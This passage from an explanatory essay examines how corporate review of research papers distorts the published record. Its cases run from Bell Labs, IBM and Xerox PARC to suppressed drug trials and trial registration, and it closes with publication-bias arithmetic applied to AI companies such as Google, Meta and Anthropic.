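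William Shockley, who led the group, wanted the patent application to include his own earlier design. But Bray (1997) recounts in *A Case Study in Serendipity* that the lawyers found an inventor named Lilienfeld had already patented the idea. Bray attributes the whole six-month delay to patent secrecy. Other groups at Bell Labs also spent the time making transistors and measuring how well they worked, so the company might have waited a while even without a patent to file. Brattain suspected that his colleagues delayed telling the most senior managers for a few weeks in case the device failed.

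Bell Labs could have lost the credit because of the delay. Physicists at Purdue University, where Bray was a graduate student, had seen related effects in the same material, germanium, without understanding them. Brattain went to hear one of them speak in January 1948 and said nothing. In the corridor afterwards, the physicist wondered aloud about placing a second electrical contact close to the first. Brattain, who had already done this, agreed that it might be a good experiment and walked away. Seymour Benzer, one of the Purdue group, saw a demonstration that summer and told Brattain, "We had no idea of this" (PBS's *The Big Announcement* (1999)).

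A week before Bell Labs announced the transistor at a press conference, research director Ralph Bown showed it to military officers and told them the date. He did not ask for permission, so if the officers wanted to classify it, they would have to raise the matter themselves, according to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999). Brattain thought that officers who were asked directly would have felt obliged to choose secrecy. None of them objected, but the military reported that someone in one of its own laboratories had a similar device and wanted to share in the announcement. Bown and Shockley hurried to Washington and established that the device was not similar.

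Bell Labs then published the physics but shared the manufacturing knowledge under licence. It gave transistors to universities more or less free, but companies needed a licence to attend its symposia. The first symposium covered transistors in general and the second covered how to make them, according to IEEE-USA InSight. AI companies make a similar division when they describe what a model can do but don't publish how they trained it.

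### Why AT&T could afford to be open

AT&T risked little by publishing its research. A manufacturer that copied a Bell Labs amplifier couldn't take AT&T's telephone customers, and if it improved the amplifier, AT&T could use the improvement in its own network. Research was also cheap for a company of that size, costing about 0.3% of the telephone system's revenue in the mid-1960s by Noll's figures. Noll credits the monopoly with giving scientists the freedom to pursue long-term work.

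AT&T also had a political reason to share its inventions, because doing so made its monopoly easier to defend. In January 1949 the US government sued to separate the company from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. The 1956 settlement, a court-approved agreement called a consent decree, required AT&T to license its existing patents free of charge to most American companies and later ones for a reasonable fee. It also barred AT&T from most businesses other than regulated communications, so the company couldn't have earned much from a secret computer design.

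Bell Labs announced the transistor eight years before the decree, so the decree can't explain that announcement, but it made openness easier afterwards. Noll writes that the old freedom became hard to preserve on the same scale when the government broke up the telephone system in 1984.

### The Schön fraud

By 2000, Bell Labs belonged to Lucent, an equipment maker that faced ordinary competition. Hendrik Schön, one of the lab's physicists, was publishing a series of remarkable results on superconductors and tiny transistors. After other scientists noticed that graphs in different papers looked alike, the company appointed a committee made up mostly of outsiders. The committee reported its findings in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002).

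The committee examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. Schön had used the same curves to represent different materials and replaced measurements with mathematical functions. He had deleted nearly all his raw data and had no working devices left to test. He had done almost all the experiments alone, and no co-author had witnessed any of the most significant results.

Beasley's committee cleared the co-authors of misconduct but found it extremely difficult to decide how much the co-authors should have checked. It held that people who put their names on a paper implicitly endorse it, but that a specialist who supplied a crystal need not answer for every measurement. It concluded that the co-authors had mostly met their responsibilities, but left one case unresolved because scientists had no agreed standard for those responsibilities.

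The report's executive summary contains no finding about the managers who cleared Schön's papers. Bell Labs knew of problems in autumn 2001 but blamed them on sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*. Its patent staff had evidently trusted the results too, since the company later withdrew half a dozen patent applications (EBSCO). Outside peer reviewers also missed the problems, and *Science* retracted eight of Schön's papers and *Nature* seven.

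A company can clear a fraudulent paper because its reviewers mainly consider the effects of publishing it, which they can do without seeing the raw data. In Noll's day, Bell Labs gave scientists numbered notebooks and had a colleague read and sign any entry that might lead to a patent. Such a signature helps prove when someone had an idea. To catch Schön, someone would have had to watch him take a measurement or repeat it. After the scandal, a spokesman told CBS News that Bell Labs would encourage more internal peer review and clarify supervisors' duty to review papers.

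### IBM's bulletin, its databases and its secrets

IBM published some inventions to stop other companies from patenting them. Its *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, which ran from 1958 to 1998, carried short descriptions of ideas that IBM wanted to remain free to use but did not consider worth the cost of a patent. Publishing them revealed little, because readers couldn't tell which of the many entries IBM planned to turn into products.

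IBM let Edgar Codd publish a far more valuable idea, the relational database, although it was already selling a different kind of database and had no product based on his. Codd, an IBM researcher in San Jose, proposed in a 1970 paper in *Communications of the ACM* that information be stored in tables that people could search without knowing how the computer had arranged it. IBM began building a full prototype around 1974, and the designers published papers about that too.

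Larry Ellison's company, later called Oracle, drew on this published work and released a commercial relational database in 1979. IBM had years to use the work before Oracle did, but it did not release its first commercial relational database until 1981, 11 years after Codd's paper. Ellison reportedly wanted his product to match IBM's prototype exactly, but IBM would not reveal its error codes.

IBM also lost its lead with the 801, an experimental computer with a deliberately simple set of instructions, despite keeping it secret. John Cocke and his colleagues began work on it in 1975, but IBM did not publish a full description until 1982. By then, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford were developing similar designs, and other companies built successful workstations around those designs before IBM did.

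IBM kept another discovery quiet for about 20 years. In 1974, its researchers found a powerful way to attack codes like the one they were designing, which became the US government's standard encryption method. They strengthened their design against the attack and, after talks with the National Security Agency, did not publish it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two academics in Israel, rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990. By then, other designers had produced codes that were vulnerable to it. Carlini's argument for open security research is largely about avoiding that kind of harm.

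### The study of deaths at IBM

IBM also fought over a paper by Richard Clapp, a Boston University epidemiologist it did not employ. Clapp worked as an expert for former employees who claimed that chemicals at an IBM plant had given them cancer. Through their lawsuit, he obtained the company's records of nearly 32,000 deaths. The judge kept his analysis out of the trial, and the jury found for IBM in 2004.

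When Clapp and a colleague tried to publish the analysis, IBM argued that the court's confidentiality order covered the data. A journal that had planned to include the paper in a special issue declined it, saying it published only reviews. Other contributors withdrew their articles in protest. *Environmental Health* published the study in October 2006. In the study, cancer accounted for a larger share of deaths among IBM's workers than in the general population, by about 7% for men and 15% for women.

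IBM had a reasonable scientific objection, because a larger share of deaths does not necessarily mean a higher risk. Suppose cancer causes 25 of every 100 deaths in the population. If a group of workers has the same cancer risk but half as many deaths from everything else, cancer will cause 25 of its 62.5 deaths, or 40%. Researchers IBM paid to study its plants found that employees had lower death rates than the general population, which is common among people healthy enough to hold a job. But this argument was for other epidemiologists to judge, and they couldn't do so properly until the paper was published. IBM had no right to clear Clapp's manuscript, but it could contest publication because it had supplied the data under a court order.

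### What leaked from Xerox PARC

Xerox opened PARC in 1970, and within a few years its researchers had built the Alto, a personal computer with windows and a mouse. Histories of the laboratory concentrate on its inventions, so much less is known about who cleared its papers than about how the inventions reached other companies.

| Invention | What PARC published | How others got it |
|---|---|---|
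| Ethernet, for linking nearby computers | A paper in 1976, after Xerox had applied for a patent | Xerox licensed it cheaply. Its co-inventor Robert Metcalfe left and founded 3Com |
| The Alto's windows and mouse | Some papers and reports in the 1970s | Xerox showed them to Apple in 1979 as part of a deal to buy Apple shares |
| Bravo, a word processor | Little | Charles Simonyi, who helped design it, joined Microsoft and led the development of Word |
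| Interpress, a language for describing pages to a printer | Nothing at first | John Warnock and Charles Geschke left and founded Adobe |

Stricter review of papers would have done very little to stop PARC's ideas from reaching other companies. Apple's engineers learned most from seeing PARC's system work, in a demonstration that PARC researcher Adele Goldberg had opposed. Warnock and Geschke left, taking their knowledge with them, partly because Xerox insisted on keeping Interpress secret.

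Poor product decisions did Xerox more damage. It didn't sell the Alto commercially, and the Alto's successor, the Star, cost more than $16,000 in 1981. Xerox did much better with the laser printer, which was close to its copier business. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) cites the printer as an invention that let Xerox recoup its investment in PARC, at least for a time, despite what rivals gained.

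### Do companies publish less when rivals benefit?

Arora and colleagues tested this idea on 3,807 listed American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. They collected about 800,000 scientific papers by the companies' employees and 1.3 million of the companies' patents. They treated a patent's citation of a paper as a sign that the inventor had used the research. They weighted each citation from another company by how much that company's products overlapped with the publishing company's.

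In simplified form, their model was:

ln(papers this year) = *a* + *b* × ln(citations by own patents) + *c* × ln(citations by rivals' patents) + controls + error

The term *a* is a separate constant for each company, so the model compares a company with itself in other years. The citation counts are from two years earlier. If companies publish more of what they can use and less of what helps competitors, *b* should be positive and *c* negative. The estimates were 0.069 for *b* and −0.076 for *c*.

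When a field is promising, a company may publish more in it while rivals also patent more, which can hide part of the second effect. Arora and colleagues therefore used differences in research tax credits, which change how much rivals patent without making the science more promising. The estimate for *c* then grew in magnitude to −0.146. For an average company, one more citation by a rival's patent was associated with about 0.21 fewer papers a year, and one more citation by its own patents with about 0.33 more papers.

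Rivals also use corporate research more than they used to. In 1990, a company's research was as likely to be cited by rivals' patents as by its own, but by 2015 citations by rivals were twice as likely, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Arora and colleagues think this may help explain why research has become a smaller part of corporate research and development.

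They do not claim to have proved cause and effect. Their data can't distinguish a company that stops doing research from one that keeps its results secret, and only the second resembles DeepMind's embargo. The sample leaves out private companies and listed companies outside manufacturing, and it ends in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. Still, the pattern fits what Dean told his staff in 2023, when he wanted Google's products to use a finding before competitors could read about it.

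### How far the comparison with AI goes

In 2017, Google looked a little like AT&T because its dominant search business paid for its research. But unlike AT&T, it had no legal monopoly to protect it when ChatGPT appeared, and Anthropic and OpenAI have no protected business.

Copying is also much faster now. A company that read about the transistor in 1948 still had to learn how to purify germanium and make reliable contacts, and many waited for the symposia. Oracle released its database nine years after Codd's paper, while OpenAI released its first GPT model one year after the Transformer paper. A six-month delay in publication would have made little difference to Oracle, but an AI result can lose much of its usefulness in that time.

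AI teams are also far larger. The transistor patent names two inventors and the Transformer paper lists eight authors, while OpenAI's GPT-4 report credits hundreds of people. One author among hundreds gains less reputation from a paper than Bardeen or Brattain did, which may weaken the pressure to publish. But a larger team also has more people who could take some knowledge of the method to a rival.

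PARC is the closest precedent for the risk AI companies face from departing staff. Its most damaging losses came when people left, and AI researchers move between competitors at least as freely. An author who resigns because a paper never came out still knows the training method that reviewers wanted to keep secret.

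## What does drug research show about sponsor control?

Medicine has the longest record of disputes over sponsors' control of publication, because drug companies pay universities and hospitals to test their products. There is also better evidence about drug companies than about AI companies, because ethics committees keep clinical trial plans and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps the results. The best-known dispute began with a contract clause that a university researcher had assumed was routine.

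### The Synthroid case

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which made the thyroid drug Synthroid, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to compare it with three other versions of the same hormone. Rennie (1997) writes in *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*, that Dong had earlier published evidence in Synthroid's favour and that both sides expected the new study to provide more. Rennie was a deputy editor of *JAMA* who also worked at UCSF, and he openly took Dong's side.

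Dong signed a contract in May 1988 under which her data was "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company. University policy banned such clauses, but UCSF had no general system for checking contracts until 1993.

Dong's team gave 22 women with underactive thyroids each of the four products in random order, for at least six weeks at a time. By the end of 1990 the researchers had found that all four were bioequivalent, meaning they delivered similar amounts of the hormone into the blood at a similar rate.

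Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. Its staff had inspected the work about three times a year and raised only small problems. Boots then listed scores of faults, including skipped steps that the agreed plan didn't require, and complained to UCSF's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor problems.

Dong sent the paper to *JAMA* in April 1994. After five experts reviewed it, the journal accepted it and scheduled it for January 25, 1995. Dong withdrew it on January 13. One university lawyer had reassured her that such clauses had never stopped a publication, but a new lawyer advised her to withdraw, and UCSF would not defend the authors if Boots sued. More money was at stake by then because Boots was selling its drug business, which BASF bought that March for $1.4 billion and merged into its subsidiary Knoll.

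While Dong could not publish her data, Gilbert Mayor and other company employees published their own analysis of it in July 1995. They did not credit her team, and the analysis appeared in a journal where Mayor was an associate editor. They adjusted the results for patients' initial hormone levels and concluded that the products were not interchangeable. Dong's team thought the adjustment was inappropriate, partly because it produced hormone levels below zero.

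The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the dispute in April 1996. That November the FDA told Knoll that it had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll stopped opposing publication within weeks, and *JAMA* published the paper in April 1997 with its content unchanged.

Dong's team estimated that Americans could save $356 million a year if half of all prescriptions were for cheaper versions. The delay may have cost them more than $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997), though that figure seems to hold only if doctors would have switched their patients promptly. Some specialists still advised patients to stay on their current brand after the paper came out.

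Knoll maintained that the study was flawed and could have put patients on the wrong drug. Rennie conceded that the study might have one weakness, because some patients' readings differed between products even though the averages were similar. Doctors could not weigh that objection until they could read the paper.

Rennie also blamed UCSF, which could have asked a judge whether the clause was reasonable. The university did better in a later dispute, when its researchers published negative results for an experimental AIDS vaccine. The manufacturer, Immune Response, began a $7 million legal action in 2000, after the researchers refused to let it insert its own statistical analysis in the paper. The dispute ended after UCSF filed a counterclaim arguing that this contract did allow the researchers to publish.

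### How common were such clauses?

Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues looked for terms giving sponsors control in the protocols, or detailed plans, of 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In half of the protocols, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve any manuscript, or both. Another 41% had milder constraints, such as a right to review the manuscript. None of the published articles mentioned any of these terms, according to a blog post, *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006). In 44 protocols from 2004, 61% gave the sponsor ownership of the data, approval of manuscripts, or both, but the samples are too small to show that control had increased.

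*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 (70.5%) mentioned an agreement on publication, and 393 of those (86.2%) gave the company a right to "disapprove or at least review" manuscripts.

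The 86% covers trials where the sponsor had a right to veto or review papers, so the share with a veto may be lower. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count vetoes and reviews separately, but merged them because the protocols' wording was so ambiguous. The sponsor stopped Dong with a veto, not a right to review.

The resulting articles rarely mentioned either kind of right. Kasenda and colleagues matched 268 published trials to agreements they could read, and 197 of the articles (73.5%) did not mention the agreement. Another 25 articles suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials restricted publication.

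A later Danish study, *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (2021), covered 42 trials approved in 2012 and 2013. It found explicit constraints in 29 of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, but in only one of the ten they partly supported. In about a third of all 42 trials, investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments on a manuscript. None of the consent documents told patients about the constraints. The researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the protocols, so they could not publish detailed examples.

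American medical schools described stricter standards in a survey that Michelle Mello and colleagues reported in 2005. Administrators who negotiate trial contracts replied from 107 of 122 schools. More than 85% would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish results. But 50% would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, and 24% would let it insert its own statistical analysis, and another 29% were unsure about the analysis, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005).

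Some of the gap may be between policy and practice, because the survey recorded what administrators thought they would accept, while the European studies recorded what trial plans contained. UCSF also had a good policy when Dong signed her contract. Mello and colleagues suggested that sponsors might take their trials to more permissive schools, though they found no obvious way for a sponsor to identify those schools in advance.

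These studies don't show how often sponsors used their powers. Rennie cites a 1997 survey of about 2,100 life scientists, nearly 20% of whom had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of those, 28%, or about 5% of everyone surveyed, said one purpose was to slow the spread of undesired results. Some of these scientists may have been protecting their own interests rather than a sponsor's.

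A company may not need a veto if its employees help write the paper. Two-thirds of the articles that Kasenda and colleagues found had at least one author employed by industry. The practice is still common. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* reports that 59% of 600 highly cited trials published after 2018 had industry employees as authors, and company analysts worked on 47%.

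### The missing antidepressant trials

The strongest evidence of selective publication comes from the FDA's files. A company seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including unfavorable ones. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the versions in medical journals. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison for four newer drugs in a paper with the same main title.

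| Trials and FDA verdict | Total | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Older drugs, negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer drugs, positive | 15 | 15 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Newer drugs, not positive | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The published articles on the older drugs covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA considered only 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive.

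The drugs also looked stronger in the journals. An effect size is the difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the usual variation between patients. For the older drugs, it was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the journal figure was 11% to 69% higher. The full data still showed that the drugs worked better than a placebo on average, but by less than doctors had reason to believe from the journals.

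The 2008 paper could not show whether companies never submitted the missing trials or journals rejected them. It is therefore evidence that publication depended on results, but weaker evidence that sponsors' contracts were the cause.

In the newer trials, of drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, the inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05, with an effect size of 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. It disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, though that restriction also favours successful results. Five of the six unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone. Two negative trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a combined analysis, which handled dropouts differently and reported a positive result. Readers had to reach the fifth page of its results section to learn that neither trial had succeeded alone.

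### Registration and reporting rules

In 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tightened its rules on sponsors, asking authors to disclose the sponsor's role and to have proper access to the data. But when Duke Health researchers surveyed 108 medical schools the following year, they found that at the typical school only 1% of contracts with sponsors guaranteed authors access to all the data from multicentre studies.

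In 2004 the editors announced their next rule, which was harder to ignore. They would publish a trial only if its sponsor or investigators had registered it in advance. A registry entry sets out the design and the main outcome before anyone knows the result, so outsiders can notice when a trial is never published or its authors switch to a more flattering outcome. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, had opened in 2000 but received few entries at first. In 2005 the registration rate rose by 73% in five months.

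Registration shows that a trial exists, but not what it found. In 2007, Congress therefore required companies and other sponsors to register many trials and to post basic results, whether or not a journal had published them. In practice, the reporting duty began only with trials due after January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*

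Turner and colleagues think these rules probably explain much of the improvement in antidepressant research, but lawsuits and bad publicity may have changed companies' behaviour anyway. They also found enforcement lax. By the time their 2022 paper came out, the US government had not collected more than $5 billion in potential fines for late results, and many journals were still publishing trials that had not been registered on time.

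As of November 2026, the FDA still did not publicly track compliance, so the Bennett Institute at Oxford runs its own tracker. The agency does pursue individual cases, and in October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, for failing to report results (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

Reporting looks better for the studies that the FDA asks for when it approves a drug. According to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, a 2026 analysis found that companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs it covered and made most of the results public. The companies knew the FDA expected the studies, so the figure is a poor guide to trials in general.

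The FDA is also making more of its own files public. *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026) describes the agency's plans, which cover the letters that tell a company why its drug was not approved.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Turner and colleagues could count missing trials because each trial is a distinct event with a starting date and a main outcome chosen in advance, and because the FDA receives both the plan and the full results. But in exploratory AI work, a researcher looking for a better way to train a model may run hundreds of small experiments, change the question halfway through and write up the version that worked. It is hard to tell when such a study begins, and no regulator appears to hold the results the researcher left out.

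The studies of contracts also relied on outside archives. Kasenda and colleagues read protocols in the files of ethics committees, which must approve research on patients. An AI company can test a chatbot on its own computers without such a committee's approval, so outsiders have no equivalent files to request.

Drug companies and AI companies also have different motives for withholding results. A drug company usually patents a drug before its large trials, so publishing a trial doesn't allow rivals to sell the drug. Its main reason to hide a result is that it is bad. AI companies also withhold good results, to keep them from competitors. The evidence from medicine therefore applies best to findings that could embarrass an AI company, such as a failed safety test, a poor comparison with a rival or a forecast of job losses. It is little help in predicting how a company will treat a paper on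 a new training method.

Medical journals also had more power over drug companies than AI conferences have over AI companies. Doctors rely on respected journals, so drug companies want to publish in them and could not easily ignore the editors' rule. An AI company that disliked a conference's rule could publish on its own website instead.

Dong was in a position more like an outside evaluator's than an AI company employee's. Her university had a policy in favour of publishing, and the drug company had authority over her only through the contract. Clearer contracts would help outside evaluators in the same way, and some evaluators have already negotiated limits on what OpenAI can remove from their reports. An employee whose company owns the research would gain much less from a clearer contract.

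### Which AI studies could companies register?

Registration would suit studies that test a definite question on a definite model or group of people.

| Type of study | Suitable for registration? | What to record in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test before a model's release | Yes | Model version, test, number of attempts, result that would count as a failure |
| Comparison with rivals' models | Yes | Models, questions, scoring method, computing time allowed |
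| Experiment on a product's users | Yes | Groups, length, number of users, main outcome |
| Study of AI's effect on jobs | Usually | Source of data, main measure, method of analysis |
| Search for a new training method | Only the final test | Older methods to compare it with, measure of success |
| Mathematical proof | No | Nothing useful |

Experiments on users most resemble drug trials, and the registered studies of Facebook during the 2020 election are a precedent for registering them. The dispute over Google's chip-design system might have been easier to settle if both sides had agreed in advance on the test chips, the methods to be compared and the computing time.

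A company could register a test without revealing how it trained the model. The entry might record only that the company will ask a numbered version of its chatbot 500 questions and count the answers that contain personal data. The deadline for results would have to be much shorter than in medicine. The 2007 law generally allows a year after a trial finishes collecting its main data, and an AI company may have replaced the model by then.

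The biggest weakness of registering AI tests is that a company can run a test privately overnight and register it only if it likes the result. A drug company can hardly run a secret trial on hundreds of patients to see whether the public one will succeed. An outside evaluator could prevent private trial runs of AI tests by writing the questions and keeping them secret until the registered test begins. For experiments on users, the company would have to register before it changed anyone's product, and an auditor could compare the registry with the company's records of those changes.

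## How can review mislead readers when every published paper is true?

Readers form their view of a technology from everything published about it. A company can mislead them without publishing anything false if its reviewers approve good news more often than bad. Doctors got a misleading picture of antidepressants in this way, because many of the unsuccessful trials never appeared in a journal.

Review can mislead readers through what statisticians call publication bias. According to *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference*, this bias exists when a study's chance of reaching the literature "depends on the results of the study". By that definition, strict review need not cause bias. Reviewers can reject a third of all papers and still leave readers with a fair picture, as long as they reject good and bad results at the same rate.

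Selective sharing can mislead readers even when the company has no influence over the research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) used models in which policy makers learn from scientists' results while a propagandist passes on only the results that suit an industry. The propagandist doesn't have to fake results or fund research, as long as chance produces some favourable results. The models show that this can work, but they don't measure how often companies do it.

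### The arithmetic of selection

Let *f* be the share of a company's finished studies that favour it. Let *r* be the chance that reviewers clear an unfavourable study, divided by the chance that they clear a favourable one. Then:

favourable share of published papers = *f* / (*f* + *r*(1 − *f*))

Suppose a company finishes 100 studies, half of them favourable, so *f* = 0.5. Its reviewers clear all 50 favourable studies but only 25 of the other 50, so *r* = 0.5. Readers see 75 papers, and 50 of them (67%) favour the company.

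| Value of *r* | Published share if 30% of studies are favourable | Published share if 50% are favourable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 30% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 83% |
| 2 | 18% | 33% |

*r* can exceed 1 at an AI company whose reviewers hold back its best training methods to keep them from rivals. The company's papers then make it look less capable than it is.

A reader who knows *r* can correct the distortion by multiplying the published odds by *r*. In the example, readers see two favourable papers for every unfavourable one. Multiplying those odds by 0.5, the value of *r*, gives one to one, so half of the studies were favourable.

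A company could therefore inform readers by publishing its refusal rates for good and bad results, even if it never released a refused paper. A single overall rate would also help. If the company in the example disclosed only that it had refused 25 of 100 studies, readers could work out that between 50 and 75 of the 100 were favourable, depending on how many of the refused ones were. The company would not have to label each refused paper as good or bad news, which is useful because many papers contain both.

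When nobody publishes the rates, statisticians can sometimes estimate them. In *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, Andrews and Kasy (2017) did this from systematic attempts to repeat published experiments and from collections of studies on one question, such as the effects of minimum wages. Both methods need many comparable studies, which outsiders rarely have for one company's internal research.

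So readers have to guess how representative the published papers are. *On Google and intellectual freedom*, a blog post about Gebru's departure, describes no longer knowing how to place the research coming out of Google Brain. The uncertainty can be large. If *r* could be anything from 0.2 to 1, published papers that are 67% favourable could come from a set of studies that was anywhere from 29% to 67% favourable.

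### Four ways review changes the record

| What happens | What outsiders may be able to see |
|---|---|
| Reviewers change the wording | A leaked draft, or a private version that an outside evaluator has read |
| Reviewers delay the paper | Tests of outdated models, or a long gap after a patent filing |
| Reviewers refuse the paper | An outside co-author's version, a lawsuit or a former employee's account |
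| Researchers never begin the project | Usually nothing |

Edits to wording, like those made to several Google papers, can make an unfavourable study read like a favourable one. If reviewers did this to five of the 25 unfavourable papers in the example, the share of published papers that read as favourable would rise from 67% to 73%, even if they refused no more papers.

A true statement can also leave out how close a judgement was. Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, while its private estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Readers of the public statement couldn't tell whether the speedup was 1.2 times or 1.9 times. According to Brinsa, the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it had a reason for its public wording.

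A delay does the most harm when the subject changes quickly. Suppose researchers finish ten favourable and ten unfavourable studies of a chatbot just as it launches, and reviewers release the favourable ones immediately but hold the others for six months. If the company then replaces the chatbot, customers will have seen only the favourable studies while it was on sale.

Projects that never begin are the hardest to correct for. Suppose researchers expect trouble and abandon 20 of the 50 studies that would have had unfavourable results. Reviewers then receive 80 studies, of which 62.5% are favourable. With *r* still at 0.5, the favourable share of published studies rises to 77%. A reader who knew *r* could correct the 77% to 62.5%, but not to the original 50%. A company that discouraged enough studies could also truthfully report that it had refused none of the studies it reviewed.

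Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their complaint against the company. They said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using its virtual reality headsets, to avoid trouble with regulators. They also accused Meta of deleting evidence of harm. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) treats this and other leaks as signs of a much larger amount of hidden research. That may be right, but leaks can't show how much research is hidden.

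### The case for review

A company normally owns the research it pays for, which gives it a good claim to decide what to release, but a weaker claim to publish half the results and let readers assume they have seen everything.

Secrecy also helps fund further research, since a laboratory that loses its lead will probably earn less and hire fewer scientists. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The commercial reason justifies keeping a training recipe private, but not a poor safety score that would not help rivals build a better model.

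Reviewers can catch errors and privacy breaches before they do harm. For example, Dean may have been right about the energy figures in Gebru's paper. A company's privacy staff can also check whether a chatbot's output contains a real person's details, which a peer reviewer may be unable to do. Authors can correct errors and remove personal details without changing an accurate conclusion.

Authors who dislike the rules can leave, as Carlini did. But Carlini called being able to dictate the terms of one's own employment "a huge privilege", and many researchers don't have it. And when authors leave, the company keeps their unpublished results.

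Leaving can bring legal risks too. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Sofia Liguori, the former DeepMind engineer, had always been prepared for Google to fire her but felt that "being sued by Google is different". Google has since said it won't hold former staff to its ban on criticism, so they can complain about a refusal more safely, but they still can't publish the refused paper.

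### The case against review

Critics object that readers treat company papers as science, and companies encourage this. Dave and Dastin noted in 2020 that Google's website said its scientists had "substantial" freedom. Defenders can answer that a paper names its authors' employer, so readers know to be careful. But readers who don't know *r* can't tell how careful to be, and those who assume the worst will undervalue honest work.

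Some scientists reacted to Gebru's departure by refusing to review Google's AI papers until the company changed its stance, according to VentureBeat. Google was then the largest contributor to AI conferences, by one analysis, and conference reviewers are volunteers. A wide boycott could have held up papers by many Google researchers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

The company also judges disputes in which it has a stake. The Next Web (2022) pointed out that Dean had signed off on the paper Chatterjee challenged. A company can let an outsider see its secrets under a confidentiality agreement, which answers the best defence of internal review, that only insiders know which details are secret. Anthropic did this in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026),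 METR may publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), and it chooses its evaluators. A similar arrangement could work when an employee appeals the refusal of a paper.

Outsiders often can't repeat the work either. In one paper, Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who discuss that paper, knew of no Facebook paper about a measure that had failed, so readers couldn't tell whether the ban was the company's first attempt or only the first that seemed to work. If a company tries ten useless measures and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

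Bak-Coleman and colleagues also argue that Meta judged good and bad news by different standards. A statistical test gives a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as large if there were no real effect. In research on benefits to well-being, Meta counted results as significant if *p* was below 0.1. In the 2020 election studies, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, with *p* = 0.015. When the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested, *p* rose to 0.076, and they did not count the result as significant. Such corrections are good practice when a study has many outcomes, but a reader who compared the two papers' conclusions could easily miss the difference in standards.

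Meta and its academic partners said their registered plans showed that they "didn't hide any of the results". Bak-Coleman and colleagues answered that the published papers did not disclose Meta's 63 temporary measures against harmful content. The objection that outsiders can't repeat the work is weaker for research on a released chatbot, which anyone can test, than for research on an unreleased model or private user data.

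Abolishing review could make the published record more one-sided. It would raise *r* to 1, but a company that expected to publish every embarrassing result might commission fewer studies likely to produce one. If the company in the example never ran 30 of its 50 unfavourable studies and published everything else, 71% of its papers would be favourable, compared with 67% under selective review.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to require independent ethics approval for studies of people, perhaps with registration, which would show how much of the research that companies attempt goes unpublished. This would make it harder to hide a finished study, though a company could still decide not to start one. The proposal would not cut companies off from academic research.

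### Listed grounds or tone?

Most of this disagreement is about what reviewers may object to and how long they may take. A limited review has a fixed deadline and a written list of grounds for objection, such as trade secrets, unpatented inventions, personal data and unfixed security flaws. A broad review also covers a paper's conclusions and tone.

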